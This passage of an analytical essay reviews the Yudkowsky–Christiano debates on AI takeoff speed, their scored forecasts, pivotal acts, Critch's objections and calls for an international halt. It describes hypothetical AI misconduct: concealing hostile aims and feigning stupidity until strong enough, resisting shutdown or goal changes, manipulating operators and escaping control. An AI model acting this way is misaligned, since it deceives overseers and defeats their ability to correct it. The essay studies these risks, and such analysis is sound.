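The two also disagreed about how typical nuclear weapons are of new technologies. Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, cars, trains, solar panels and almost every other technology, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like the atomic bomb. Christiano regarded the bomb as close to the limit of what is plausible. Even the bomb took years of work and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky said he expected AI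 to be different from other technologies, and that he would worry about it much less if it resembled coal or even nuclear weapons.

On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. DeepMind had trained its earlier program MuZero on 200 million frames, so the gain might have been as large as 2,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought a gain that large would falsify Christiano's view. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen then estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the preceding two years, which would make another fourfold gain ordinary. DeepMind also published a similar result within weeks, which made it less likely that outsiders had overtaken it.

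Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano but noted that one such case is weak evidence. Even if progress is jerky, most weeks will be uneventful, so a gradualist will be right about many small predictions in a row, while someone who expects jumps will be right about a larger one every year or two. A fair comparison has to cover a whole set of predictions, and neither man had drawn one up beforehand.

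### When AI takes over AI research

Christiano's fourth premise depends on the growth model described earlier, in which AI overtakes people when the two are about equally fast, and each doubling after that takes less time than the one before.

Yudkowsky replied with the reactor analogy, in which a feedback loop has a sharp threshold. He also doubted that "as fast as people" meant anything measurable, and asked when human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He thought early AI would resemble a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which is nearly worthless until it can handle the rest.

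*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an older argument of Yudkowsky's about speed. Engineers once took about a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip. If minds that ran a million times faster did the same thinking, and thinking were the only thing required, the doubling would take about 47 seconds. In practice, factories and experiments would take much longer. Christiano answered that AI of moderate speed would come first, so research would already be moving quickly before any system ran a million times faster than a person.

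The disagreement became clearest when Cotra asked about takeoffs lasting anywhere from two hours to two years. Christiano proposed asking how long each AI would need, working alone, to turn itself into a superintelligence. He guessed that this time halves each year. At that rate, an AI needing two hours would arrive about thirteen years after one needing two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI needing two years would come first, but doubted that it would come as much as two years earlier.

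Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long the first AI able to do this would take. She thought Yudkowsky expected a short time, while Christiano expected a very long time that would shrink as AI improved. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. No experiment could settle it in 2021, because no existing system could do the task, however long it ran.

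Christiano did allow for one kind of sudden takeover. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started using it, he thought a fast takeoff was very likely. A ban on automated AI research could have this effect if governments kept it for several years and then let it lapse, because AI would by then be far better at the work than people. Anyone who proposes a halt therefore needs to plan how it will end.

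### Why weaker AI might give little warning

Yudkowsky thought that even if Christiano was right about the technology, weaker AI would do little to change the world or alarm people before dangerous AI arrived.

His first reason was regulation. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years. Better house designs are little use where building houses is illegal. He therefore expected the economy to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

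In their 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra objected that he was looking at the wrong industries. They expected early growth to come from chips, data centres, factories, solar panels and robots, where regulators interfere less and at least some countries would be willing to build. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its chips, and programmers had begun to use AI to write routine code. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that if chip production were 2.5% of the world economy and AI quadrupled it, total output would rise by less than a tenth, but that would look much more like part of a takeoff.

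His second reason was concealment. An AI that wants to act against its developers but can hide only 95% of what it is doing would do nothing, because they would probably notice the remaining 5% and shut it down. A slightly better AI that is certain of hiding everything has no such reason to wait, so a small increase in ability can completely change an AI's behaviour. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to behave well, and perhaps pretend to be stupid, for a year.

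This argument is more convincing than the comparison with chimpanzees because it doesn't depend on a jump in the technology. But it assumes that the earlier systems judge their own chances accurately. An AI that overestimated its ability to hide would act too soon and get caught, giving developers a very useful warning. Yudkowsky expected developers to miss the subtler signs. An AI that understands a little of its situation would avoid doing things its operators dislike, and he thought the operators would praise it for being well behaved.

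Yudkowsky also doubted that people would respond well to a clear warning. Christiano had predicted in his essay that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky compared this to Covid, which had alarmed everyone for well over a year, yet governments had not rushed to build more vaccine factories and American regulators had kept to their usual pace.

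Yudkowsky's last reply was that everyone still dies. Companies might earn a fortune from a superhuman translator for six months, but that would do nothing to align the next system. Christiano partly agreed, saying that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI is almost unrelated to takeoff speed. In the November comments he added that he was predicting that performance would grow smoothly, not that the risk would emerge gradually. One reader of the September log complained that Yudkowsky had answered a question about speed with a claim about extinction. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky did identify a gap in the argument, because a long interval lowers the risk only if people use it to make later systems safer.

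### Where the two sides missed each other

Until late in their first conversation, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was predicting that AI products would leap from worthless to enormously profitable. In fact, Yudkowsky expected regulators and slow-moving companies to keep even a brilliant prototype off the market. Yudkowsky kept attacking the idea that earlier systems would contain 90% of the same technology as later ones. Christiano had no strong opinion about that, as long as the earlier systems could do practically the same things.

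Readers of the September log had a similar misunderstanding over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One of them plotted how well successive models predicted text and found GPT-3 perhaps a year or two ahead of a fairly steady trend. Branwen replied that the score was irrelevant because nobody had worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Both were right, because a model's error can fall smoothly while the model suddenly becomes able to do arithmetic or write a working program, and the danger depends on such abilities.

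Strategy depends on whether two things happen before dangerous AI systems arrive. The first is that people put weaker systems to good use, so that software companies have repaired their products with AI and alignment researchers have had years of help from it. The second is that governments and rival developers come to believe in the danger and are ready to act. Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a reason to doubt the first, and his points about concealment and Covid are reasons to doubt the second. None of these points requires a sudden jump in ability, so someone could accept all of Christiano's premises about the technology and still expect people to waste the time before dangerous systems arrive.

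### The bets and how they turned out

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept describing people with gradualist views as surprised by events, and offered to bet with him on almost anything. They found it very hard to agree on a bet because both expected most trends to continue over the next few years. Yudkowsky thought some trends would break sharply upwards, but he could not say which. He was much more confident about the final stage, though he expected nobody to survive it to collect on a bet. They did put several guesses on record, and events have since tested some of them.

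Christiano's clearest success was his forecast about investment. In 2021 he estimated that spending on AI research was around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach "absurd levels" quite fast, with perhaps $10 trillion going into the whole effort to build transformative AI. Yudkowsky said that people should start to suspect Christiano was right once spending on particular projects passed $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of perhaps twenty.

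In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together told investors to expect about $500 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. Spending is now well above Yudkowsky's lower threshold but still far below the higher one. These figures don't rule out his suggestion that the decisive system could be an odd prototype at the edge of a very rich industry.

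Christiano guessed that products based on Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021, would quickly reach something under $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives $80 million in 2025. Late in 2025, the makers of two coding assistants, Cursor and Claude Code, each reported that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, which together is more than twenty times what Christiano's guess implied.

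Yudkowsky gained little from this error, because he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much. He and Christiano had discussed a rule under which Christiano would win if income rose along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier. GitHub's assistant already had more than a million paying subscribers by early 2024, so the industry's income did pass through the hundreds of millions of dollars on its way to billions. Growth was much faster than Christiano expected, but it happened the way he expected, with people buying a mediocre product that companies kept improving.

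**Nvidia.** Christiano estimated that Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, was selling them at about ten times what they cost to make. He predicted that competitors would erode this markup and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He was wrong. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in the financial year ending January 2022 to about 75% three years later. Between the debate and the end of 2025, its shares rose roughly eightfold, while those of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he had suggested for comparison, rose about two and a half times.

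Yudkowsky had declined to make his own prediction, so he earns no credit as a forecaster for this outcome. However, it is weak evidence against Christiano's third premise. Nvidia kept a large lead for years in one of the most heavily funded industries in the world, which makes it more plausible that a leading AI project could do the same.

The best-known bet was on whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's first log, Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. Christiano first put it below 4%, then raised it to 8% after noticing that four correct answers had been enough for gold in some years. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was also about 8%.

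In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had considered this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule it should at least double the odds favoring his way of forecasting over Christiano's. This is only modest support, because Yudkowsky too had thought failure was more likely.

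Christiano's other predictions about the contest were more accurate. He gave only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2025 neither system solved problem 6. In 2024 DeepMind's entry solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics. Problem 3 therefore counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. Christiano had also said that if AI won gold, it had only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems.

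Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. In early 2022, an OpenAI system solved two past Olympiad problems. DeepMind's 2024 entry reached the silver standard, one point short of gold, and AI reached gold a year later. Christiano badly misjudged how soon this would happen, but the wager tested forecasts of timing more than the argument about sudden jumps. People who cite it as a victory for fast takeoff are claiming too much.

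Other predictions remain hard to score. Yudkowsky expected that GPT-3's successors would need at least one large architectural innovation before they really seemed to understand what they were doing. Christiano expected larger models with routine adjustments, and perhaps a different training objective, to be enough. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and this brought large gains in mathematics and programming. The change could count as either the new training objective Christiano had allowed for or the innovation Yudkowsky had expected. They had never agreed on what would count as large, and by Yudkowsky's own classification the field was already making several large changes a year.

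Christiano also listed signs that would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. One was slow growth of the AI industry, which has not happened. Another was AI that looked very clever but added little value. There is some evidence of this, since world output was still growing by roughly 3% a year when AI reached the gold standard in mathematics, although AI companies' revenue was rising very quickly. The doubling test has no result yet, because world output has not doubled within four years or within one.

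### Christiano's odds

The tone of Christiano and Yudkowsky's November discussion made their views seem further apart than they were. In the comments on it, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff by the doubling test, meaning that output doubles in one year without first doubling over a complete four-year period. He put 10 to 20% on Yudkowsky's more extreme picture. These were more than token concessions, because he gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one in which explosive growth never happens.

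Christiano had chosen the four-to-one ratio partly because he thought history had no precedent for such an abrupt acceleration. A reader pointed out that one set of estimates of past world output contains two, both around the time people took up farming. Christiano accepted the correction, though he suspected that better data would make those accelerations look less abrupt. Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, estimated about a three in ten chance of a fast one, in which a strategy that works only in a slow takeoff would fail. Yudkowsky gave no comparable overall estimate.

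## Why a fast takeoff is said to require a decisive act

If even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance, somebody ought to have a plan for one. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly favour a decisive act, and their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. One AI system can gain enormous power over the rest of the world in a short time.
2. Several developers will soon be able to build such a system.
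3. Aligning a system so that it stays safe through such growth is very hard, so at least one developer will probably fail.
4. Once an unaligned system has grown, weaker aligned systems cannot stop it.
5. People cannot prevent its creation by ordinary means, such as laws and treaties.
6. Therefore, somebody has to prevent its creation first, using an AI that is limited enough to align and strong enough to do the job.

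The conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth premise, which supporters often leave out. The first four show only that somebody has to prevent such systems, and governments might do that with inspectors instead of an AI. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does include a version of the fifth premise when he summarizes Yudkowsky as believing that every known act that would stop further powerful AGIs requires a powerful AGI.

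### Which premises depend on speed

The first premise is directly about speed. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky first published in 2022, describes several ways one system could quickly become overwhelming. The system might break into other people's computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. It might also order custom proteins from a manufacturer and persuade someone to mix them into the first stage of a microscopic factory. In his third conversation with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that if developers lose control of a sufficiently smart AGI, "it will FOOM", his word for runaway self-improvement.

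MIRI later gave a simpler reason to expect AI to pass quickly through the human range. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

These are good reasons to think that AI will not get stuck at human ability, but they provide little evidence about how long it will take to go further. The protein story also assumes that an AI could make an entirely new kind of machinery work after very few experiments, which nobody has shown. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was then working on governance, noted that Yudkowsky's early writing had concentrated on self-improvement and missed how far developers would get by simply adding chips. Yudkowsky admitted the oversight but said that he had been describing what happens after an AI becomes capable enough, not how it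 gets there. He is right that the oversight doesn't refute his claim, but the claim has not passed any test.

Yudkowsky's argument does not require takeoff to happen within days. In his first conversation with Ngo, he guessed that fewer than five years would separate AGI of roughly human ability from AGI that could destroy the world. Many people would call a takeoff of that length slow. He also guessed, very tentatively, that AGI would kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. By 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week, so useful AI has had more time to spread than he expected.

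The fourth premise depends heavily on takeoff speed, because speed determines how far the unaligned system can get ahead of the aligned ones. But it could also be true in a slow takeoff if attacking is much easier than defending. An AI trying to cause a pandemic needs only one lethal virus to work, while the defenders have to protect billions of people from every virus it might design, so an aligned AI of equal ability could fail to stop it. A slow takeoff would then help only if people used the extra time to build defences.

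The second premise hardly depends on takeoff speed, since it rests on cheaper computing and the spread of published methods. *AGI Ruin* estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In a slow takeoff, the leader might be only modestly ahead of those five when they gain that ability, whereas in a fast one, the leader's AI could have decided the outcome long before then.

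Speed affects the third premise by setting a deadline. Yudkowsky thinks that a deadline alone, or having only one attempt alone, would make alignment terrifically dangerous by historical standards, and he expects researchers to face both. A slower takeoff would relax the deadline, but a failed attempt with a sufficiently powerful system would still be fatal. The fifth premise also depends on speed, because governments need time to reach agreement, but Yudkowsky doubts that they would use extra time well.

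### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak AI cannot do it

Anyone who tried to stop all AGI projects today would face opponents of roughly equal ability. Yudkowsky argues that an AI no cleverer than its makers would not change this. He told Ngo that a pivotal act probably requires an AI noticeably better than people at engineering microscopic machines. If human cleverness were enough, he said, he would be trying to gather the smartest people left alive to do it directly.

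This argument leaves out how many copies of an AI a company could run. A million copies, each as good as a competent engineer, might do a great deal that no existing group of people can do, such as checking most of the world's software for security holes. It is much less clear that they could stop every other AGI project, which a pivotal act requires.

Ngo suggested three things that a fairly limited AI might do, and Yudkowsky rejected each of them:

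- **Alignment research.** Ngo proposed an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing microscopic machines. If someone could align an AI well enough for that, it would be more sensible to have it perform some easier pivotal act first.
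- **Monitoring.** AI could help to monitor all AGI projects, so that the United States and China could work on a joint project without fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky thought governments would never accept strict enough monitoring, and that any monitoring they did accept would fail once the know-how spread. He added that the AI would be doing little of the work, so if the plan were possible, people could start on it already.
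- **Persuasion.** An AI could provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare the most important decision-makers into slowing down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation, and thought it was about the worst possible field in which to try to align an AI.

His answer about persuasion is the least convincing, because Ngo had included demonstrations and proofs. A regulator who watches a model deceive its overseers in a laboratory learns something true without being manipulated, and the model doesn't have to be superhuman at anything. The harder problem is whether the regulator would then do enough.

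Yudkowsky did think that AI might become superhuman at mathematics without becoming dangerous. A theorem-proving AI could rely on a huge number of shallow patterns, and a computer could check its proofs without anyone having to understand them. He said that if a pivotal act consisted only of proving a theorem, he would immediately make it his priority. AI has since become very good at proving theorems, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop the next developer from building dangerous AI.

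In October 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an equally shallow AI could invent nanotechnology, the engineering of machines molecule by molecule. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 gave some reason for hope. Critics had once told Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold 2 largely did so without being generally intelligent. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was different because engineers would have to invent new concepts for it. They could not train an AI on millions of attempts, since real experiments are expensive and detailed simulations would take an infeasible amount of computation. He also thought that an AI able to invent such concepts in an unfamiliar field could notice that the world contains humans.

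Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. He reasoned that if nanotechnology needs such deep thought, AGI may be further away, which leaves more time to use narrow systems. Christiano later objected that the first AI systems to do impressive engineering will probably learn it through smaller tasks that give quick feedback, rather than all at once. Developers will then combine the systems' abilities in large projects that at first include many people. Aeroplane manufacturers work much like this, since no employee has practised building a whole aeroplane millions of times. This makes Yudkowsky's point about expensive experiments weaker than it looks, although somebody would still have to supply the new concepts.

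### Why he thinks strong AI is dangerous to align

An AI strong enough for a pivotal act has to consider a vast number of possible plans and pick the ones that lead to a particular outcome. Yudkowsky thinks any sufficiently powerful search of this kind is dangerous, whatever its purpose. His analogy is that an AI trained to drive red cars will in practice be able to drive blue cars too, because the skill is the same. Likewise, an AI that can overcome every physical obstacle to building a complicated machine will probably be able to overcome people who get in its way.

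MIRI's guide to the 2021 conversations quotes an analogy from Soares, who moderated them. A laser that has to hit a small, distant target in all conditions needs ways to refocus in fog and change direction when it meets a mirror. To a planning AI, people who try to shut it down or change its aims are like the fog and the mirrors. Its developers want it to correct for every disturbance except the ones they cause, which is an odd exception for a machine that is useful only because it reaches its target.

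Ngo asked whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans for hypothetical situations and left people to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that somebody could describe the real world to it as the next hypothetical situation, and it would then produce powerful plans for the real world with no other change to its workings. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the assigned problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

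Asking the AI for a short, general plan doesn't help much. People don't need the AI for a plan they could have thought of themselves. To find any other plan, the AI must understand and work through a great many details of the world, even if the plan fits on one page.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that performed the decisive act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. To limit the danger, he would keep the AI from thinking about any subject it doesn't need, and would limit how much it can attend to at once, raising that limit slowly and no further than necessary. He doesn't think these precautions would be enough.

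Christiano disputes much of this. He argues that in almost every field, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it, so people could verify plans they could never have invented. He also expects developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so alignment never has to hold through a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones. Both arguments are stronger if takeoff is slow. People check things at human speed, so if AI improves a hundredfold in a month, they may still be a month behind in checking it, even with continuous training.

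The conclusion therefore depends on an unproven assumption that some AI is both weak enough to align and strong enough to perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's own reasoning makes such an AI seem unlikely, because the stronger his case that weak systems are useless and strong ones are deadly, the less room there is for a system in between. He told Ngo that on its present course humanity was well over an order of magnitude away from surviving.

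### How speed makes the act seem both necessary and possible

A fast takeoff would make a second laboratory's mistake more dangerous, but it would also give the first laboratory the power for a decisive act that might prevent the mistake, because rapid growth magnifies small leads. If AI ability doubled every month, a laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival might be able to disable every other project before anyone could resist. If ability took a year to double, rivals and their governments could resist a laboratory with the same lead effectively.

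This is why people who expect a fast takeoff can find a pivotal act more plausible than it first sounds, while people who expect a slow one tend to think it unnecessary and absurd. Both views are internally consistent, but expecting a fast takeoff makes the act look easier than it would be, for two reasons.

First, the laboratory has to align its AI, test it and carry out the act before its lead runs out. If ability doubles every month, the AI it would use in the sixth month is twice as capable as the fifth month's, and researchers would know less about it than about the weaker versions before it, even though they would need to trust it more. They could stop to study a weaker version, but their rivals would be catching up in the meantime.

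Second, an aligned AI may need a bigger lead than an unaligned one. Suppose the precautions Yudkowsky describes make an AI only a quarter as effective. If AI capability doubles every month, they cancel two months of the laboratory's lead. A three-month lead would shrink to one month, and the laboratory's restricted AI would be only twice as capable as a rival's unrestricted one. An unaligned AI with the same three-month lead would keep its full eightfold advantage. A takeoff could therefore be fast enough for one unaligned system to take over the world but too slow for a careful laboratory to prevent such a takeover.

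### The objection that states would resist

Christiano's political objection is to the power that the act requires. A laboratory that could disable chips worldwide against their owners' wishes could also do almost anything else. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that this power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. The laboratory might promise to stop after dealing with the chips, but nobody could enforce the promise.

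A government that learned of such a plan might take over the laboratory, cut off its electricity or bomb it, and would have good reason to act before the AI was ready. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates both how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world secretly. A very fast takeoff would give governments less time to respond, which weakens the objection that the plan would fail but strengthens the objection that nobody should hold such power, because the plan would then depend on surprising everyone it affects.

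Christiano admits that it would be historically unusual for governments to restrict powerful computers through ordinary politics, but he thinks this is still more likely than Yudkowsky thinks humanity's survival is. Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the chance of an unexpected "miracle" saving humanity was more or less than 10%, and Yudkowsky said it was less. Someone that pessimistic about the alternatives should not dismiss a treaty just because it has only a 10% chance. The comparison is fair only if the 10% refers to a treaty that would hold, since a weak one would leave the next developer as dangerous as before.

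### Critch's objections and his alternative

Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that intending to perform a pivotal act does harm even if nobody ever performs one. He summarised the argument two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. If laboratories learn that one of them plans to destroy everyone else's chips, the others will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to perform their own version of the act first. In terms of the earlier formula, each project then has less time for safety and is more likely to build an unaligned system.

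To carry out the plan, the laboratory would also need to hire staff willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good. Critch points out that a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might disagree about the greater good and leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive.

Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that if any single actor able to change the world's course is bound to be dangerous, nobody should encourage single actors to try. He would prefer many institutions to bring about the change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different companies and states would design, build and install the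 parts, one jurisdiction at a time.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all the chips to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another reader asked what would happen if the devices were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

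Readers also argued about whether a rogue AI could hack the immune system. One, who seemed to know a lot about hardware, explained that engineers can make some machines practically impossible to hack by giving them a fixed program and very few inputs. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI would need many inputs and frequent updates. This is probably right, since the detector would have to recognise new kinds of AI as they appeared.

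Yudkowsky's questions show that a result can be just as coercive when many institutions bring it about, but they don't address Critch's point about how laboratories would behave in the meantime. A company would probably react less desperately to a security standard that several governments introduced in stages than to a competitor's plan to destroy its chips. However, Critch deliberately set aside the important question of whether his proposed immune system would be enough.

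Defenders of pivotal acts have two further replies. First, they say that survival requires such an act, however unpleasant, and that a person can believe this without wanting any existing AI company to attempt one. This is reasonable, but it offers little comfort if companies hear that a pivotal act is needed and ignore the caveat about who should attempt it. Second, they say people should look for less destructive acts. For example, a laboratory could copy careful researchers into computers and have the fast copies watch for dangerous projects and stop each one separately. That would do much less damage than melting every chip, but the laboratory would still have the power that worries Christiano.

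Critch's alternative would take years, so people could not start it when a two-month takeoff begins and still finish in time, but they could complete it beforehand. A fast takeoff therefore means that the world's protection has to be in place early, but not that one laboratory has to provide it.

### From a pivotal act to an international halt

MIRI eventually put its hopes in governments. In 2022 this looked unlikely, because *AGI Ruin* insisted that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. It argued that even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. By 2025 MIRI was asking for something very close to that. MIRI's *The Problem* called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and so did Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

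In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 unless an international authority monitors them. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods. They think other powers should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if the country that built it ignored all warnings.

The change of plan follows from MIRI's earlier reasoning. If nobody can align an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, the argument leaves hope only if its fifth premise is false and people can prevent dangerous AI without such an act. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky already had no promising ideas for alignment research in early September 2021 and described the situation as "incredibly grim". In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it thought very unlikely to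 succeed in time. Political action had also become more promising. In 2023 hundreds of scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the current edition of *AGI Ruin* cites it as a sign that the danger is now widely accepted.

Yudkowsky had been very doubtful about governments in 2021. In his third conversation with Ngo, he thought the most anyone could hope for was cooperation like that between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war. He thought governments would more likely do nothing in advance, as before the 2007 mortgage crisis.

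Ngo answered in October that a similar pessimist in the 1930s would have expected people to be building nuclear bombs in their back yards within 30 years of the first one. Yudkowsky agreed that the world had handled nuclear weapons surprisingly well, but he thought AI would be harder to control. His reasons were that uranium is not available everywhere, that the machines that enrich it were difficult to build, and that a bomb doesn't keep making its owner richer until it passes some unmarked point and destroys the world.

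The researcher Carl Shulman joined Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion and described what had made earlier treaties work. The biological weapons treaty had no verification system, and the Soviet Union kept developing the weapons. Agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and he thought they had worked. Shulman said the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be a nice statement of safety principles that everyone signed before building AGI anyway. His examples suggest that a halt might work, but only if inspectors can find what they are looking for.

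Better software would make that harder every year. OpenAI found that researchers reduced the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, an AI that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 in seven years and about 50 in fourteen. Inspectors can easily find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but 50 would fit in a small room. A treaty that covered only today's largest data centres would therefore gradually stop working, even if every country obeyed it, which is why the book sets such a low limit and also wants to stop research on efficiency.

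An agreed halt could be both a pivotal act and a pivotal process. It would be a process in Critch's sense because many states would have to keep contributing to it through years of inspections. It could also be an act in Arbital's sense, since that definition allows any number of actors and depends on how much the step changes the future. Whether it would be pivotal depends on how it ended. A halt that lasted until researchers had solved alignment would qualify, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time to make people more intelligent so that they have a better chance of solving it. A halt that collapsed after ten years with no progress would only be a delay, and it might be followed by the very fast takeoff that Christiano expects if people suddenly start using AI for research after a long refusal.

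A halt answers some of the objections to a pivotal act much better than others. No laboratory would need to align a powerful AI, impose its will on the world, or plan a secret attack on its competitors. But Yudkowsky asked Critch who would monitor the world's computers and what would happen to countries that refused, and both questions apply equally to the treaty Yudkowsky now wants. He and Soares answer the second one plainly. An international authority that could order the destruction of data centres would still hold a great deal of power, although, unlike a laboratory with a superintelligence, it would have to answer to several governments.

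A halt also doesn't require anyone to have a large lead, so rapid growth doesn't make it more feasible. Speed does affect inspection. Inspectors would have several chances to discover a hidden project that needed three years to go from human ability to overwhelming power, but if it needed only three weeks, they would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on.

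## Why a slow takeoff is said to favour incremental strengthening

In a slow takeoff, the first system able to endanger humanity would arrive in a world where slightly weaker AI already wrote most software, ran factories and guarded computer networks. Inspectors looking for a hidden AI project would have capable AI of their own, and so would everyone the project threatened. Christiano's case for an incremental strategy depends on weaker AI already being this widespread. If most of the weaker systems are aligned, a dangerous new system has to compete with all of them, and nobody has to stop every dangerous project with a single act.

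His plan depends on alignment being competitive: an aligned AI must cost about as much as an unaligned one and work about as well. He wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces well enough for people to hold their own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. If a developer's precautions made its AI a quarter as useful, it would lose customers to less careful rivals, and aligned systems would do little of the world's work.

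Yudkowsky's plan needs aligned AI for one narrow task, so that AI can be heavily restricted, while Christiano's needs aligned AI that is good at nearly everything. Christiano thinks this is the core of their disagreement, because Yudkowsky very much doubts that anyone can build aligned AI with such broad abilities. If Yudkowsky is right, a slow takeoff does not make the incremental strategy work, because the systems spreading through the economy would be unaligned.

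### Research, demonstrations and agreements

Alignment research is the most direct of the routes Christiano describes. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. This contradicts the scenario in which an AI improves itself far beyond human ability before any AI has helped much with safety.

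He admits that this help doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is ten years of research away and a solution to alignment is fifteen. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after two years and the solution after three, which is still too late. When a reader asked why AI would help alignment more than it helps dangerous research, Christiano answered that it only has to speed up good developments as much as dangerous ones. But that is enough only if alignment would have been ready in time anyway, or if people move effort from dangerous research to alignment. Developers could do this quickly by assigning most of their AI workers to safety for six months, though a company with close rivals would risk falling behind.

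A laboratory demonstration of deceptive AI would persuade more doubters if researchers published the method and rival laboratories reproduced the result on their own models. Christiano doesn't expect the danger to become obvious without such work. He thinks there will probably be no strong consensus until AI already poses a meaningful risk of extinction every year.

AI could also help rivals reach and keep agreements. Two companies that both want to slow down must agree on what counts as slowing down, how each will check on the other, and what happens after a violation. AI systems could compare far more possible terms than a team of lawyers, then read the records from each company's chips continuously and report any discrepancies. Yudkowsky's doubt that governments would accept strict enough monitoring applies here too, although two companies can begin with an agreement much weaker than a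 worldwide halt.

A demonstration or an agreement can help by delaying dangerous AI, even if it doesn't stop it for good. Christiano asks how much delay people gain each year. If dangerous AI is *R* years away, and each year's measures push the date back by *s* years, it arrives after *R*/(1 − *s*) years. If *R* is three, dangerous AI arrives after six years when *s* is 0.5 and after thirty when *s* is 0.9. If *s* is 1 or more, it never arrives. Christiano thinks people could plausibly gain more than a year of delay per year, even without AI's help.

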